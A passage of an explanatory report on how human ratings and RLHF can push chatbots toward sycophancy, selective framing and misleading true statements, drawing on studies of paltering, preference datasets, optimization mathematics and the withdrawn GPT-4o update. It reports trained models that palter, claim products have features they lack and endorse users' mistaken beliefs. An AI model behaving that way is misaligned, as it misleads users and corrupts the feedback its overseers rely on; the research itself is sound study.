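Trust works differently here from the opinions in the other experiments. The participants' general belief about the system was true, and a survey before and after might have found no change in it. Each wrong answer could still exploit that belief. The participants' verdict on the particular answer did change, and that verdict is also what a developer would collect as feedback.

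An earlier experiment in the same paper, with 192 people, gave participants more chance to question the system. Each participant discussed four questions with an older model, GPT-3.5. Recchia and colleagues had chosen the questions so that the model's initial answer was wrong on exactly one. Participants reached the correct answer to that question in 72 of 192 cases. In 20 of the 72, the model gave the right answer during the conversation, and in 40, the participant caught it in a contradiction or worked out the answer by questioning it in different ways.

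Before talking to the model, half of the participants also read arguments it had written for both possible answers. They moved less towards the model's initial answer than the others, and in an exploratory analysis they were more accurate on the questions where that answer was wrong. Their overall accuracy was not significantly better. Contradictions were among the most useful clues in this experiment, but Recchia and colleagues expect them to help less against a more capable system whose wrong answers are consistent with one another.

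## Selective framing with true statements

Contradictions can expose a wrong answer, but true statements never contradict each other. Suppose the user with the leftover antibiotics had received a different reply: "Most people who take antibiotics for a cold feel better within two weeks." This is true, and it suits the user, who already believes in the treatment and hopes to hear that it works. But it leaves out that people who take nothing recover just as quickly. An evaluator who checked every word would find nothing false and could still be misled.

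Besides leaving facts out, an answer can stress some facts more than others. Emphasis can affect even a reader who already knows all the facts.

### Values and weights

Researchers who study framing often treat a judgement as a sum of considerations. The political scientists Dennis Chong and James Druckman set out this model in *Framing Theory*, a review from 2007:

attitude = v₁w₁ + v₂w₂ + …

Each value v is how good or bad a person thinks something is in one respect, and each w is the weight they give that respect. The weights add up to 1.

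Suppose a city resident rates a new tram line's shorter journeys at +6 and its cost to taxpayers at −4. If she gives each a weight of 0.5, her attitude to the tram is 0.5 × 6 − 0.5 × 4 = +1. She then asks a chatbot about the tram, and its answer describes the shorter journeys at length but mentions the cost in half a sentence. If this leads her to change the weights to 0.8 and 0.2, her attitude rises to 0.8 × 6 − 0.2 × 4 = +4, even though her beliefs about the journeys and the cost haven't changed.

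Persuasion, in the narrow sense, changes the values a person assigns to considerations, while framing changes their weights. To move the resident to +4 with equal weights, a persuader would have to convince her that the shorter journeys are worth +12 or that the cost is a gain of +2. She would probably resist either claim, but she has no claim to dispute when the chatbot only changes the emphasis.

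*Media Framing of a Civil Liberties Conflict and Its Effect on Tolerance* (Nelson, Clawson and Oxley, 1997) reports two experiments that tested whether news stories have this kind of effect. In the first, participants watched one of two local television reports about a Ku Klux Klan rally. One report treated the rally as a matter of free speech, and the other as a disruption of public order. People who saw the free-speech report expressed more tolerance for the Klan. The second experiment used a simulated electronic news service and had the same result.

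Nelson and colleagues also looked at how the reports had done this. The framing changed how important participants thought public order was, but not how readily ideas about free speech and public order came to mind. So the reports seem to have changed how people weighed these ideas, and not simply reminded them of one they had forgotten.

Values and weights are harder to separate when a consideration is new to the reader. If the resident had never thought about the tram's cost, it had no weight in her judgement, so an answer that mentions it both informs her and gives it weight.

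Every answer has to put something first, and even honest answers affect how much weight readers give each consideration, so framing isn't a fault in itself. It becomes a problem for human feedback when the emphasis that earns the highest rating differs from the emphasis that would best help the evaluator judge the matter.

### Why silence should give a seller away

Economic theory suggests that leaving out bad news should backfire. *Good News and Bad News* (Milgrom, 1981) models a salesman who can conceal facts about his product but can't misstate them, perhaps because the law forbids it or a demonstration would expose him. If the buyer can tell that he is withholding something, she assumes the worst, so his best strategy is to disclose everything.

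Suppose a phone's battery lasts 4, 8, 12 or 16 hours, each equally likely, and the seller knows which. A buyer who hears nothing about the battery might expect the average, 10 hours. Sellers whose batteries last 12 or 16 hours will therefore tell the buyer. The buyer can then work out that a silent seller has a battery lasting 4 or 8 hours, 6 on average, so sellers with 8-hour batteries will tell the buyer too. After that, only sellers with 4-hour batteries have any reason to keep quiet, so a buyer who hears nothing can conclude that the battery lasts 4 hours.

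The reasoning holds only if the buyer knows that the seller has something to disclose. Milgrom points out that his model is extreme because the buyer can verify even the statement "I have reported everything I know." He did not explore what happens when the buyer cannot verify this.

In the phone example, suppose half of all sellers have never tested the battery, and the buyer can't tell which ones. Sellers with 4-hour or 8-hour batteries can now keep quiet and pass for sellers who don't know. Two-thirds of the silent sellers really don't know, and their batteries last 10 hours on average. The other third are hiding batteries that average 6 hours, so a careful buyer will expect 8.7 hours from a silent seller. Her estimate is right on average, but it is more than double the actual life of a 4-hour battery. A buyer who never suspects that sellers hide test results will still expect 10 hours.

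Many evaluators are more like the unsuspecting buyer. The user who read about colds and antibiotics probably didn't notice that the reply made no comparison with people who took nothing. *What the Seller Won't Tell You* (Milgrom, 2008) gives the example of a furnace salesman whose chart shows one model with a lower lifetime cost. A buyer who doesn't know what other models exist, or what fuel price the chart assumes, can't tell what it leaves out.

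Limited space can also be an innocent reason for omissions. In a second version of the 1981 model, the buyer can take in only a few of the available facts. The salesman reports the most favourable ones, and the buyer concludes that the rest are no better than the worst he reported. If a product has ten features scored out of 10, and he reports scores of 9, 8 and 8, she assumes that the other seven score 8 or less. Any chatbot answer of reasonable length will also leave out most of what could be said, so an omission does not prove that the answer is slanted.

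A buyer who suspects every seller of choosing the best facts would also be unfair to candid sellers. If a salesman reports scores of 9, 8 and 2 because the buyer ought to know about the 2, she would conclude that the other seven features score 2 or less. She would then underrate the product, so the salesman still does better by choosing the best facts.

Evaluators who compare two answers side by side have some protection, since one answer may mention what the other leaves out. This protection weakens as the omission becomes more common. If half of a model's drafts include an awkward fact, half of all random pairs will contain one draft that includes it and one that doesn't. If only 5% of drafts include it, fewer than 10% of pairs will.

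### Examples chosen to fit a hypothesis

A chatbot can also select true examples that fit what a user already thinks. In *A Rational Analysis of the Effects of Sycophantic AI*, Rafael Batista and Thomas Griffiths work out mathematically how such examples affect people who take them for a fair sample.

Suppose a thousand sales managers each think it 60% likely that price is the main reason they lose customers, and 40% likely that slow deliveries are. A chatbot asks each manager for a guess, and they answer in proportion to their beliefs, so 600 name price and 400 name deliveries. The main reason, whichever it is, accounts for three in four lost customers. The chatbot then shows each manager one real lost customer's case from the company's files, chosen as if the manager's guess were right. A manager who named price therefore has a three in four chance of seeing a customer who left over price.

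By Bayes' rule, a manager who sees a customer who left over price raises his belief in price from 60% to 82%, and a manager who sees one who left over deliveries lowers it to 33%. The average belief in price rises to 70% among managers who named price and falls to 45% among those who named deliveries. Both groups have become surer of their own guess, but the average over all thousand managers is still 60%.

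Batista and Griffiths prove in general that when a chatbot samples examples from the user's own hypothesis, the average belief in each hypothesis doesn't change. Each user still grows more confident with each example. If deliveries are the real problem, 600 managers will end up almost certain that the problem is price, even though every customer they saw was real. If the chatbot had drawn its cases at random from the files, all thousand managers would have moved towards blaming deliveries as they saw more cases.

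A persuasion experiment that compared average beliefs before and after would find no effect here, even once every manager had become nearly certain.

To test the idea, Batista and Griffiths used a version of a puzzle that the psychologist Peter Wason introduced in 1960. They told 557 people that 2-4-6 followed a hidden rule. The rule was that all three numbers must be even, but a participant might guess that the numbers go up by 2. 8-10-12 fits both this guess and the real rule, so it seems to confirm the guess, whereas 2-8-14 fits only the real rule. In each of three rounds, participants stated their guess and rated how likely it was to be right, from 0 to 100. A chatbot based on GPT-5.1 supplied a new sequence after each guess.

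Participants were randomly given one of five chatbots. The table shows how those with four of them did.

| How the chatbot chose sequences | Found the rule | Average change in confidence |
|---|---|---|
| At random from sequences of even numbers | 29.5% | −56.8 |
| To contradict the participant's guess | 14.1% | −20.6 |
| To fit the participant's guess | 8.4% | +9.5 |
| No instructions on how to choose | 5.9% | +5.4 |

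With the fifth chatbot, which had instructions to validate people's thinking enthusiastically, 11.8% found the rule.

Most people in every group failed to find the rule, but the groups differed in whether people realized it. About 70% of those who saw random sequences failed, and this group had lost most of its confidence by the end. In the group with the uninstructed chatbot, 94% failed and average confidence rose, even though the chatbot gave no one a false example.

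The fivefold difference between 29.5% and 5.9% comes from an exploratory comparison, not a planned one. The group with random sequences also had the most dropouts, with 16% never giving a final confidence rating, compared with 2% of the group whose sequences fitted their guesses. Dropouts could have inflated the discovery rate, but the rate would still have been about 25% if a sixth of the group had left and none of them would have found the rule. The planned comparison between sequences that fitted the guess and sequences that contradicted it showed no significant difference in discovery, although the difference in confidence was large and clear.

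Batista and Griffiths conclude that an ordinary chatbot behaves much like one told to confirm the user's guess. Their equivalence test allowed discovery rates to differ by up to 11.9 percentage points, a wide margin when both rates are below 10%. Their conclusion is better supported for users' confidence, which rose significantly with the ordinary chatbot.

The puzzle makes this kind of error unusually easy, because a guess like "goes up by 2" is narrower than the real rule, so examples can easily fit both. A selection that favours the user's view can still inform them if it includes enough from the other side, as the ordinary chatbot's selection did in Conlon and Schwardmann's experiment.

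The rule-discovery experiment shows that well-chosen true examples can strengthen a belief, but Batista and Griffiths report no ratings of the chatbots. Participants might have liked the confirming sequences or found the surprising ones more useful.

### Misleading truths after training on satisfaction

*Machine Bullshit* (Liang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) measured both satisfaction and misleading statements. It uses "paltering" for statements that are literally true but give a misleading impression. Its example is a financial adviser who mentions a fund's strong past returns and leaves out its high risks.

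They compared two small Llama models from Meta before and after RLHF aimed at immediate user satisfaction. In the test scenarios, a customer of a virtual shop wants a product with a particular feature but can see only the prices, while the chatbot has a list of features that may be incomplete. In one scenario, the customer wants a television with an OLED screen, and the list gives no screen type for two of the three televisions. The chatbot reported this before RLHF, but afterwards it told the customer that those two "could potentially deliver" deeper blacks and more vibrant colours.

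Training worked in the sense that more than 80% of responses earned the top rating, 48% more than before. Liang and colleagues used a separate language model to check for paltering and three other kinds of misleading language. They then used a regression to estimate how each kind affected the outcome of the customer's purchase, with the other three held fixed. A negative number in the table means customers did worse when that kind of language was present.

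| Kind of language | Increase in frequency | Effect on the customer before training | Effect after training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Paltering | 57.8% | −0.49 | −0.89 |
| Claims without evidence | 55.6% | −0.58 | −0.53 |
| Flowery language without substance | 39.8% | +0.11 | +0.08 |
| Vague qualifiers such as "many experts say" | 26.8% | −0.15 | +0.04 |

Paltering became more common and more closely associated with bad purchases. The regression can't show that paltering caused all of the harm, because it did not control for whether the product had the feature the customer wanted. A chatbot has more reason to palter when the product lacks it, and customers may do worse with such products even without paltering.

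Training also made plain falsehoods much more common. When the cheapest product lacked the feature, the larger model claimed the product had it 11.8% of the time before training and 67.9% afterwards. When the list didn't include this information, the figure rose from 20.9% to 84.5%. The experiment therefore shows that misleading truths helped raise satisfaction, but not that training favoured them over lies.

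The models seem to have kept much of the knowledge they stopped reporting. Liang and colleagues asked them multiple-choice questions to find the probability, p, that they assigned to a statement, and recorded whether they asserted it to the customer (y = 1) or denied it (y = 0). They then calculated

index = 1 − |correlation between p and y|

which is 0 when a model's claims follow its own probabilities exactly and 1 when the two are unrelated. (The index is also 0 for a consistent liar, because it ignores the sign of the correlation.) Training raised it by 0.285.

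The customers saw only the prices, so they could not tell from the answer that something had been left out. In Milgrom's terms, they faced a seller who might or might not have known about the screen. An honest chatbot would have had to disappoint them, and customers who rate a chatbot straight after the conversation reward it for avoiding disappointment.

The increases were much smaller outside the shop. Paltering rose by 7.9% on scenarios covering 100 kinds of AI assistant and by 4.1% on political questions. Paltering is also difficult to measure. People who labelled examples of the four kinds of language agreed only slightly more often than chance, though the language model's labels matched the majority's 70% to 90% of the time.

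Liang and colleagues tested five models on political questions, with and without a left-leaning or right-leaning viewpoint added to the prompt. For Llama-3.3-70b, adding a viewpoint raised the share of responses with paltering (misleading with true statements) from 0% to 19%. The models date from 2024 and the comparison involved no ratings, but it shows that a stated political view alone can make a model's selection of facts more misleading.

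### Whether framing changes or exploits a belief

Framing can exploit an evaluator's existing state or change it. In the earlier formula, that state includes the evaluator's standards and tastes, so a shift in weights belongs to the change term. When the resident's attitude to the tram rises from +1 to +4, a survey will record a persuasion effect of 3 points even though both her values stay the same. Persuasion experiments therefore capture this part of framing, and if the effects they measure fade, shifts in weights probably fade too. A defender of the argument from small persuasion effects can fairly count these shifts as changes in what people want.

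The usual experiment measures only the total effect, so it can't show how much came from new values and how much from new weights. To separate the two, researchers would have to ask people about each consideration and how much it matters to them, as Nelson and colleagues did for public order.

An optimizer can also match the weight an evaluator already gives each consideration, without changing it. Suppose two answers about the tram contain the same facts, but one emphasizes journey times and the other cost. A commuter might rate the first 8 out of 10 and the second 6, while a neighbour worried about taxes gives the opposite ratings. A chatbot that knows whom it is talking to can give each person the answer they prefer and get 8 from both. If neither changes their mind about anything, the persuasion effect is zero and the 2-point gap belongs entirely to the exploitation term.

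Persuasion experiments don't measure that gap, since they record people's opinions of the tram, not of the answer. The experiment on climate messages, which did record opinions of the messages, suggests that an optimizer would gain more from avoiding a frame that clashes with the evaluator's values than from finding one that matches them. A direct test would keep the facts and conclusion the same, vary only the order and emphasis, and record ratings of the answer as well as attitudes toward its subject.

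A before-and-after survey misses omissions, just as it misses the confirmed belief about antibiotics, because it detects only changes. If the resident has never heard about the cost of the tram, her attitude is +6, and an answer that leaves out the cost keeps it there. At equal weights, an honest answer would have lowered it to +1.

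## Agreement in training data, and how optimization enlarges it

In most of the experiments described so far, researchers told a chatbot to agree or disagree with people and recorded how people rated it. Developers train models on preference datasets, which are messier. Each contains thousands of pairs of answers that differ in length, accuracy, tone and much else, and records which answer each rater chose. Researchers who examined several of these datasets found a fairly weak preference for agreement, but training can turn a weak preference among raters into a strong tendency to agree in the model.

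These studies measure agreement with the user who wrote the prompt, whereas the agreement premium defined earlier concerns agreement with the evaluator. The user and the evaluator are the same person when people rate answers to their own questions, but a hired rater may not share the user's view.

### How strongly raters prefer agreement

Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models*, made an early estimate from 15,000 pairs of answers in HH-RLHF, a public dataset from the AI company Anthropic. For each pair, they had GPT-4 judge which answer showed more of each of 23 features, such as being truthful, assertive, well written or in agreement with the user. They then looked for the weights that best predicted the raters' choices:

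P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + e^(−(α₁φ₁ + α₂φ₂ + …)))

Each φ is +1 if answer A has more of a feature, −1 if B has more, and 0 if they are equal, and each α is the weight of that feature. This is the Bradley–Terry formula again, with the difference in reward built from features people can name. It predicted 71.3% of the choices in a separate test set. A preference model (another name for a reward model) with 52 billion parameters, trained on the same data, reached about 72%, so the 23 features left out little that such a model could use.

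Agreement with the user was consistently among the features that best predicted which answer raters preferred, though it was not always the top one. No single feature changed an answer's chance of winning by more than about 6 percentage points, so an answer that agreed more with the user but was otherwise equal to its rival would win at most about 56% of the time. Raters also preferred truthful answers.

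Because the formula holds the other features equal, including truthfulness, the weight on agreement comes close to an agreement premium. But GPT-4 supplied the truthfulness labels, and if it missed an error that raters noticed, the formula could attribute a win to agreement when the cause was accuracy. The agreement feature was also very broad, covering the user's "preferences, biases, and beliefs". For example, when a user asks for a vegetarian recipe, an answer without meat agrees better with their preferences, and raters should prefer it.

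### Agreement that a claim deserves

In *From Preference Data to Personalization* (2026), Meta researchers Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues tried to separate deserved agreement from undeserved agreement. They used a language model to find the claims in each user's message and judge whether each was valid, contested, invalid or impossible to verify. The model also scored each answer from 0, a strong challenge to the user, to 6, explicit validation. It matched the majority label of three human annotators on 92% of 299 test items.

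They applied the grader to three datasets. HH-RLHF comes from crowdworkers who chose the more helpful answer as if they had written the request themselves. Chatbot Arena collects votes from members of the public who compare answers on an open website. Community Alignment comes from annotators in five countries, who compared four answers at a time for a project on differences in values. The gap in the table is the share of pairs in which the preferred answer was more agreeable, minus the share in which it was less agreeable.

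| Dataset | Preferred answer more agreeable | Equally agreeable | Less agreeable | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HH-RLHF | 35.5% | 39.6% | 24.9% | +10.6 |
| Chatbot Arena | 28.4% | 51.8% | 19.8% | +8.6 |
| Community Alignment | 15.8% | 69.8% | 14.3% | +1.5 |

In many pairs, the two answers were equally agreeable. When they differed, raters chose the more agreeable one about 59% of the time in HH-RLHF and Chatbot Arena, and about 52% of the time in Community Alignment.

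Raters were often right to mark down answers that disagreed with the user, because an answer that disputes a true statement is usually worse. When a user made a valid factual claim, the gap was 14.5 points in HH-RLHF, 14.2 in Chatbot Arena and 4.1 in Community Alignment. Results for other kinds of claim varied much more.

| User's claim | HH-RLHF | Chatbot Arena | Community Alignment |
|---|---|---|---|
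| Valid, factual | +14.5 | +14.2 | +4.1 |
| Contested, moral or interpersonal | +14.7 | +19.6 | +3.3 |
| Contested, about the nature of AI | +11.1 | +12.1 | −3.2 |
| Invalid, moral or interpersonal | +3.4 | +23.4 | −2.3 |

Chatbot Arena voters leaned heavily towards answers that went along with invalid moral or interpersonal claims, such as a user's one-sided story about why a friend deserved to be humiliated, while annotators for Community Alignment leaned slightly against such answers. The figures may be imprecise, because some rows could rest on little more than 100 comparisons. With 100 comparisons, half of them tied, a gap of 23 points would have a margin of error of about 13 points either way.

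Bhattacharjee and colleagues conclude that the data weaken the simple explanation that raters generally prefer flattery and models learn it from them. They support this with a stricter measure that counts only answers endorsing a claim they should have challenged. The rate of such answers was higher among preferred answers than rejected ones by 2.0 points in Chatbot Arena, 2.3 in HH-RLHF and 0.1 in Community Alignment.

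These gaps are tiny partly because few pairs could produce them. In Chatbot Arena, only about 20% of pairs contained one answer with unwarranted agreement and one without. Within those pairs, voters chose the answer with unwarranted agreement about 55% of the time. The share was about 58% in HH-RLHF and 50% in Community Alignment. A reward model learns how to score unwarranted agreement from the pairs that differ in it, so a 55% win rate is more useful than a 2-point gap for predicting the effect of training.

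The win rates are still rough estimates, because the answers in a pair also differed in other ways, and in Chatbot Arena they usually came from different models. Random mistakes by the grader would pull the win rates towards 50%, so the true preference could be stronger.

Raters also tended to reject unwarranted disagreement. In the Chatbot Arena pairs where exactly one answer wrongly challenged the user, they chose the other answer about 74% of the time. This is good evidence that they care about accuracy when the user is right. But Bhattacharjee and colleagues point out that if most users' claims in a dataset are valid, the preferred answer will usually be both accurate and in agreement with the user, so a reward model may learn to reward agreement in general.

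### Why the way of collecting ratings matters

Raters had different roles in the three datasets. Chatbot Arena voters are not hired to rate answers and can choose the one they like. HH-RLHF crowdworkers have to imagine being the user, which may encourage them to sympathize with the user. Bhattacharjee and colleagues suggest that Community Alignment annotators may have judged answers with values more explicitly in mind.

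The datasets also differ in their conversations. Chatbot Arena had the largest share of users who seemed unwilling to hear disagreement, and raters generally preferred agreement more strongly in conversations with such users. For valid claims in Chatbot Arena, the gap was 21.8 points when users seemed closed to disagreement and 13.4 when they seemed open to it.

Higher stakes did not reliably make raters more demanding. As the possible harm from wrongly agreeing rose from low to high, the gap fell from 12.5 points to 2.9 in HH-RLHF, as one might hope, but rose from 7.8 to 16.3 in Chatbot Arena.

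Chatbot Arena and Community Alignment differ in too many ways for anyone to attribute the contrast between them to a single feature of the rating process. The contrast does show that the size of people's preference isn't fixed. A developer who measured it in one dataset could be badly wrong about its size, or even its direction, in another.

### From a small lead to a large one

Training can enlarge even a slight preference of 55 to 45, as it enlarged the three-to-one vote in the earlier example. Shapira and colleagues analyse how this affects agreement with a false belief. They start from the earlier formula, in which training multiplies each answer's old probability by e^(βr), where r is the reward and β is the optimization strength, and then rescales the results to add up to 1.

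Take a single prompt in which the user states a false belief. Let A be 1 for answers that agree with the belief and 0 for answers that correct it, and let p be the share of agreeing answers before training. Shapira and colleagues prove that

change in the agreeing share = Cov(A, e^(βr)) / average of e^(βr)

The covariance, Cov, is positive when two quantities tend to be high together, and both it and the average use the model's answers before training. So agreement becomes more common exactly when agreeing answers tend to carry more weight than correcting ones. The condition is easier to see with the two groups written separately, where m₁ is the average weight of agreeing answers and m₀ the average weight of correcting ones:

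change in the agreeing share = p(1 − p)(m₁ − m₀) / average of e^(βr)

When β is small, e^(βr) is close to 1 + βr, so comparing average weights is nearly the same as comparing average rewards. Under weak optimization, agreement therefore grows if agreeing answers have a higher average reward than correcting ones. Shapira and colleagues call this difference the mean reward gap. If the Bradley–Terry model describes raters exactly, the gap equals the average log-odds that an agreeing answer beats a correcting one. Comparisons between two agreeing answers, or between two correcting ones, don't affect the gap.

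For a worked example, suppose that 30% of a model's answers agree with the user's error at first. Raters prefer agreement 55% of the time when they compare an agreeing answer with a correcting one, and every answer within a group earns the same reward. The gap in reward is the natural logarithm of 55/45, or 0.20. Training multiplies the odds of agreement by e^(0.20β):

new odds of agreement = (30/70) × e^(0.20β)

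At a strength of 1, the odds rise from 0.43 to 0.52, so 34% of answers agree with the error. The share is 76% at a strength of 10 and 96% at 20. The table shows the same calculation for other preferences among raters.

| Raters prefer agreement | Share agreeing at strength 1 | At strength 10 | At strength 20 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 45% of the time | 26% | 5% | 1% |
| 50% of the time | 30% | 30% | 30% |
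| 55% of the time | 34% | 76% | 96% |
| 58% of the time | 37% | 92% | over 99% |

Optimization enlarges a preference for correction just as readily. If raters choose the correction 55% of the time, strong training almost eliminates the error. In this model, stronger optimization produces a larger change in whichever direction the raters prefer.

Raters' preferences stay the same at every optimization strength, and the increase in agreement would barely show in their ratings. On this prompt, the original model agrees 30% of the time and the optimized model agrees 96% of the time, but raters comparing the two directly would choose the optimized model in only about 53% of cases. A developer would record that as a slight improvement.

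The factor p(1 − p) means that agreement grows slowly at first when a model rarely agrees with the error. Shapira and colleagues point out that this protects a model well if it is confident in its own knowledge. But the protection weakens under strong optimization. If only 1% of answers agree at first and raters still prefer agreement 55% of the time, the share reaches 7% at a strength of 10 and 36% at a strength of 20.

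### Choosing the best of several drafts

Best-of-N selection enlarges agreement by a slightly different route. Give each draft a rank U between 0 and 1, equal to the share of the model's answers that score no higher. A draft with rank U beats one random rival with probability U, and it beats N − 1 independent rivals with probability U^(N−1). Shapira and colleagues show that

change in the agreeing share = N × Cov(A, U^(N−1))

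In the worked example, every agreeing draft scores higher than every correcting draft, so an agreeing draft is selected whenever there is one. The probability of this is 1 − 0.7⁴, or 76%, with four drafts and 94% with eight. Selection depends only on how the drafts rank, so these results would be the same whether raters had preferred agreement 51% or 99% of the time.

In practice, rewards vary within each group, and a slight preference for one group leaves the two heavily mixed in the ranking. Best-of-N is then more likely to select from whichever group has more of the top-scoring drafts.

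### What the worked example leaves out

Real rewards also vary within each group when a developer retrains the model, and this variation can reverse the result. Suppose agreeing answers always earn a reward of 1. Of the correcting answers, nine in ten earn 0, and one in ten is so clear and tactful that it earns 3. Weak optimization favours agreement because the average correction earns only 0.3. Starting again from 30%, the share of agreeing answers rises to 34% at an optimization strength of 0.5, but falls to 7% at a strength of 2 because stronger optimization makes the excellent corrections common.

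The reversal can also go the other way, if a few agreeing answers are exceptionally appealing. As optimization gets stronger, the outcome depends more on the best-scoring answers of each kind, so a developer can't predict it from average rewards alone.

The theory also assumes unlimited comparisons, a reward model flexible enough to fit them, and training that reaches the exact optimum. Developers have limited data and computing power, and they stop training early. Shapira and colleagues acknowledge that errors in the reward model, or training that exploits those errors, could alter the effect they predict. The strengths of 10 and 20 in the example are illustrative, not estimates for any deployed system.

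The single-prompt example leaves out that raters may favour agreement on some prompts and correction on others. Suppose they favour agreement 55 to 45 on 35 prompts in a hundred and favour correction by the same margin on the other 65. At a strength of 10, agreement with errors rises from 30% to 76% on the first group and falls from 30% to 5% on the second. The overall average stays at 30%, so a benchmark that reported only the average would show no change, even though the model had become much worse on the first group.

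### What real reward models favour

Shapira and colleagues' measurements suggest that such a mixture is realistic. They added to factual questions either a hint of a mistaken belief, such as "I think the answer is X but I'm really not sure", or a challenge to a previous answer. For each prompt, they generated 64 answers with instructions to support the user and 64 with instructions to be accurate, then scored them all with public reward models. The supportive answers had the higher average reward on roughly 30% to 40% of the prompts.

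The proportion was similar for reward models with about 0.4, 3 and 7 billion parameters, so increasing model size within that range didn't solve the problem. Challenges to a previous answer produced slightly more cases than hints did.

Some of the reward gap may reflect style rather than agreement. The instructions could also have made the supportive answers warmer or more assertive, and Shapira and colleagues did not control for the answers' length or intensity of tone. One of the questions was also flawed, because it asked for the model's favourite colour and suggested blue, which gave the model no factual error to correct.

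Shapira and colleagues then tested whether the reward gap predicted the direction of change by applying best-of-N selection to answers from a different model. As N grew, agreement with the user's mistake became more common on the prompts where the average reward favoured agreement and less common on the others. The same model also agreed with users' mistakes more often, across all the prompts, after reinforcement learning than before it.

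Sharma and colleagues found a similar mixture in 2023, using the preference model that Anthropic used to train Claude 2. The preference model chose among up to 32 drafts, and as the number of drafts grew, the chosen answers less often gave in to users' mistaken suggestions or repeated their mistakes about who had written a poem. This is evidence that optimizing for the model's scores can reduce sycophancy. But its choices were less sycophantic still when the researchers added a request for truthful answers to the conversation it was scoring, so its usual scores left room for improvement.

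Two kinds of sycophancy increased during the reinforcement learning that produced Claude 2. The model adjusted its feedback on a text further towards the user's opinion of it, and it repeated users' mistakes about poems more often. The model was already sycophantic before this stage, so earlier training must have contributed as well.

### Agreement growing during training

Bhattacharjee and colleagues tracked agreement through a training run that used an AI judge instead of human raters. They asked a language model to write scoring instructions for qualities such as supportiveness, empathy and social harmony, without mentioning sycophancy. Some of the instructions rewarded sycophancy anyway. Those for social harmony favoured answers that "avoid contentious corrections even when the user is factually wrong".

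For each of 20 qualities, the researchers trained one copy of a small Llama model with instructions that emphasized the quality and another with instructions that favoured its opposite. They measured how often each copy endorsed a claim it should have challenged. The table shows the average difference in this rate between the two copies.

| Training steps | Extra unwarranted agreement when the judge emphasized the quality |
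|---|---|
| 10 | 0.34 points |
| 250 | 1.07 points |
| 500 | 1.66 points |
| 1,000 | 2.95 points |

The scoring instructions stayed the same throughout, so the growing difference came from longer training. By the end, the copy with the emphasized quality was more sycophantic than the other in all 20 cases.

The effect is far smaller than the jump from 30% to 96% in the worked example. Even after 1,000 steps, the average rates were 39.9% and 36.9%. The researchers had also picked qualities that seemed likely to encourage agreement. When they picked 20 at random, the differences went in both directions. The experiment is good evidence that training can enlarge an unintended reward for agreement, but it provides little evidence of how often developers create such a reward or how much it grows in larger systems.

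Trained models also respond to information about the user. In a separate test of 14 models, Bhattacharjee and colleagues placed a one-paragraph profile of the user before a message containing a claim that called for challenge or qualification. When the profile matched the user, unwarranted agreement rose in every model, by an average of 7.0 percentage points. The smallest increase was 0.3 points, for Claude 4.6 Opus, and the largest was 21.4, for GPT-4o Mini. Unwarranted agreement hardly changed when the profile described somebody else.

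The rise fits the earlier explanation of why personal information added so little in the British persuasion experiments, where the chatbot could not choose which side to take. The profiles were synthetic and the messages were designed to pressure the models, so real users would probably see smaller effects. The test also recorded no ratings, so it can't show whether people would have liked the agreement.

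### The user's view and the rater's own

A rater who prefers an answer that agrees with the user might be favouring the user's view or their own. Shapira and colleagues describe both possibilities. In one, the rater doesn't share the user's belief but likes the answer that seems more supportive or saves the user from embarrassment. In the other, which they call self-agreement, the rater holds the same mistaken belief and prefers the answer that matches it. (The earlier account of newspapers and managers gives reasons why people might reward agreement with their own views.)

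The distinction affects who should do the rating. Suppose raters choose the answer that matches their own belief 80% of the time, and 30% of people hold a certain misconception. If the users who hold it rate the answers to their own questions, agreement wins 80% of the comparisons. If the developer sends the same answers to randomly chosen raters, agreement wins only

0.3 × 80% + 0.7 × 20% = 38%

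Training would then strengthen the correction instead of the mistake. Having other people rate the answers helps less when the misconception is widespread. If 60% of people hold it, the agreeing answer wins 56% of comparisons even among independent raters. If raters favour agreement out of kindness to the user, changing the raters may make no difference.

Shapira and colleagues conjecture that reward models and chatbots become more sycophantic when trained on ratings from the people who wrote the prompts than when trained on independent ratings. They call this author coupling. They did not test this conjecture, since their theorems take the raters' preferences as given.

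The preference datasets provide mixed evidence on whether people favor agreement more when they judge answers to their own prompts. Chatbot Arena voters do judge answers to their own prompts, and they showed by far the strongest preference for agreement with invalid moral claims. But HH-RLHF raters, who judged as if they had written the request, chose unwarranted agreement at least as often overall (58% of the time, against 55% for Arena voters). The datasets differ in too many other ways to isolate the effect of authorship. A cleaner test would give the same pairs of answers to the people who wrote the prompts and to independent raters.

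Sharma and colleagues ran an experiment with 266 common misconceptions. Crowdworkers compared an answer that supported the misconception with one that corrected it and explained why. The workers were not the users who held the misconception, and they could not look anything up. They usually preferred the correction, but less reliably when the misconception was harder to recognize as false.

These raters had little personal reason to defend the user's mistake, though some may have shared it. The sycophantic answers were also unusually persuasive, because the researchers had used a preference model to choose the best of 4,096 drafts for each. Some raters may have come to believe a wrong answer while reading it, like the evaluators in Wen and colleagues' experiment. If so, they preferred the answer partly because it had changed their belief, even though the user's belief stayed the same.

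Anthropic's preference model did worse, rating the sycophantic answer above a correction without an explanation 95% of the time. It usually rated explained corrections higher than the sycophantic answer, but for the hardest misconceptions it still favored the sycophantic answer 45% of the time. A correction without an explanation may be a less useful answer, so the 95% figure doesn't isolate a preference for agreement, and the comparison with explained corrections is fairer.

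Using more raters doesn't remove a preference they share, and such preferences may have sources other than shared beliefs. In *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data*, Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk (2026) hypothesize that stressful working conditions could also push many raters' choices in the same direction, but they report no test of this.

### The withdrawn GPT-4o update

In April 2025, OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o, one of the models behind ChatGPT, because the update had made it sycophantic. Shapira and colleagues cite OpenAI's post about the episode, *Sycophancy in GPT-4o*, as a public account consistent with their theory. According to their summary, OpenAI attributed the change to giving too much weight to short-term preference signals during training.

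A developer usually combines several signals into one reward, so the weight on each can determine which kind of answer gets the higher reward. Suppose that users' immediate reactions score agreement with an error 0.2 higher than correction, while another signal, such as expert review, scores correction 0.3 higher. With equal weights, the combined reward is 0.05 higher for correction. If the developer raises the weight on users' reactions from 50% to 70%, the reward is 0.05 higher for agreement. If a model initially agreed with the error 30% of the time, training at a strength of 20 would lower that share to 14% with equal weights and raise it to 54% with the new ones.

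These numbers are invented, and the company's explanation of its own mistake is weaker evidence than a controlled experiment. Both show how an update could make a chatbot much more sycophantic even if its users' beliefs and preferences had not changed.

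## What repeated correction can and cannot repair

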